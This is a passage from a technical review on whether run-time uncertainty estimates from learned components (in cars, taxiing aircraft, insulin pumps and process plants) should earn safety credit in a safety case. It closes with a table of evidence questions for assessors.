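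Belief fell when the detector overlooked several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, and then slowly recovered. The update rule therefore worked as designed, but Herd and colleagues did not check whether low confidence predicted more failures later. The simulator also supplied the position of every cone, whereas a real car lacks the data to identify the cones it has overlooked. The published procedure counts an image without any cones as a success. At ten images a second, an hour on an empty road would add 36,000 successes and produce very high confidence in the detector, even though it had detected no cones.

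Asaadi and colleagues checked their uncertainty estimate against real errors in a simulated taxiing aircraft. In the weather and light that their uncertainty model was trained on, 68% of errors fell within one standard deviation and 91% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected of a normal distribution. The estimated uncertainty grew in fog and evening light, which is a useful warning. But during part of a run in clear weather, some errors fell outside two standard deviations even though the estimated uncertainty had grown. A developer who wants to use a run-time confidence score should supply at least this kind of comparison and repeat it in the conditions where the score matters most.

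### Should an uncertainty estimate earn safety credit?

Safety credit is the reduction in calculated risk that a developer may claim for a safeguard. Kläs and colleagues allow developers to claim it for run-time warnings. The best argument for this is that developers can rarely take a learned component completely out of the safety-critical path. If a car keeps its speed because its predictor gives a high probability that a person will stay on the curb, safety depends on that probability whether or not it appears in the safety case. To include it in the risk calculation, the developer has to measure it. Kläs and colleagues also warn that ignoring run-time evidence could keep useful systems from being built.

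In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) and *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and having something outside them check or guard their output. Engineers can't explain exactly how a trained network works, as they can with conventional software, and tests alone can't make up for that. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they add that, on this view, nobody can assure the accuracy of a picture of the world built by learned perception.

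Their case is strong because an uncertainty estimate usually depends on the same inputs and training data as the prediction, so both can fail together. The larger the share of dangerous errors a developer claims the warnings catch, the more a wrong claim can understate the remaining risk. If the developer claims 30% and the warnings catch none, the remaining risk is 1.4 times the claimed risk. If the developer claims 99% and the warnings catch 90%, it is ten times the claimed risk.

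Where a simple safe state exists, the developer should rely on an independent safeguard for safety. In a distillation column, a trip with its own switch can shut off the feed and heating without any prediction. The plant loses little by giving the uncertainty estimate no safety credit, because the estimate can still improve performance, for example by letting the controller run closer to a limit when the estimate is good.

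A moving car has no equally simple safe state. A safeguard that reacts to people on the curb has to recognize them and predict what they will do, which probably requires another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and ask that the second model differ from the main one, though two models trained on similar recordings may still make the same mistakes. The developer can avoid relying on either model by making the car slow down near everyone at the curb. If the car goes faster than that, the safety case has to rely partly on a learned prediction.

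A dose cap can support only part of the safety argument for an insulin pump. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and the cap allows half a unit above the background rate. That extra insulin can lower glucose from 120 to 95 mg/dL, but exercise could lower it further. A cap strict enough for every such case would leave glucose too high after meals, so the argument also has to rely on the pump's glucose forecast, though only to a small degree. IEC 61511 limits a protection layer in a plant's control system to a risk reduction factor of 10. The argument should claim no more than that for the forecast's uncertainty estimate, which is less independent of the error it has to catch.

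### Questions for the assessor

The quickest check is to ask the developer to repeat the risk calculation without any credit for the uncertainty estimate. If the result changes a lot, the evidence for the estimate needs the closest examination. If the developer can't answer one of the questions below, the assessor should restrict the system to conditions in which the answer doesn't matter, or withhold approval.

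| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What harm does the top claim limit, how often may it happen, and in which conditions? | Hazard analysis, numerical target and operating range, all dated before the first test |
| Do the test data match the conditions of use? | Share of each condition in the test data and in recent operating logs |
| How many independent cases support the failure rate? | Number of patients, journeys or production runs, as well as of forecasts or images |
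| Is the uncertainty estimate right while the system acts on it? | Closed-loop coverage in each operating mode, and the longest run of misses |
| Does the response to uncertainty come in time? | Tests that measure the time from warning to safe condition, and logs of every fallback |
| What if the uncertainty estimate is wrong? | Calculated risk without its credit, and tests of each safeguard with the estimate deliberately falsified |
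| Could one fault disable the predictor and its safeguard? | List of shared sensors, software, power supplies and training data, and tests that disable each shared part |
| Does a run-time confidence score predict failures? | Observed failure rates at high, medium and low scores, on data not used to build the score |
| How soon would anyone notice that the claim is no longer true? | Detection times and false alarm rates from tests with added faults |
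| Which version does the evidence describe? | A record linking each result to the versions of the predictor, intervals and controller |
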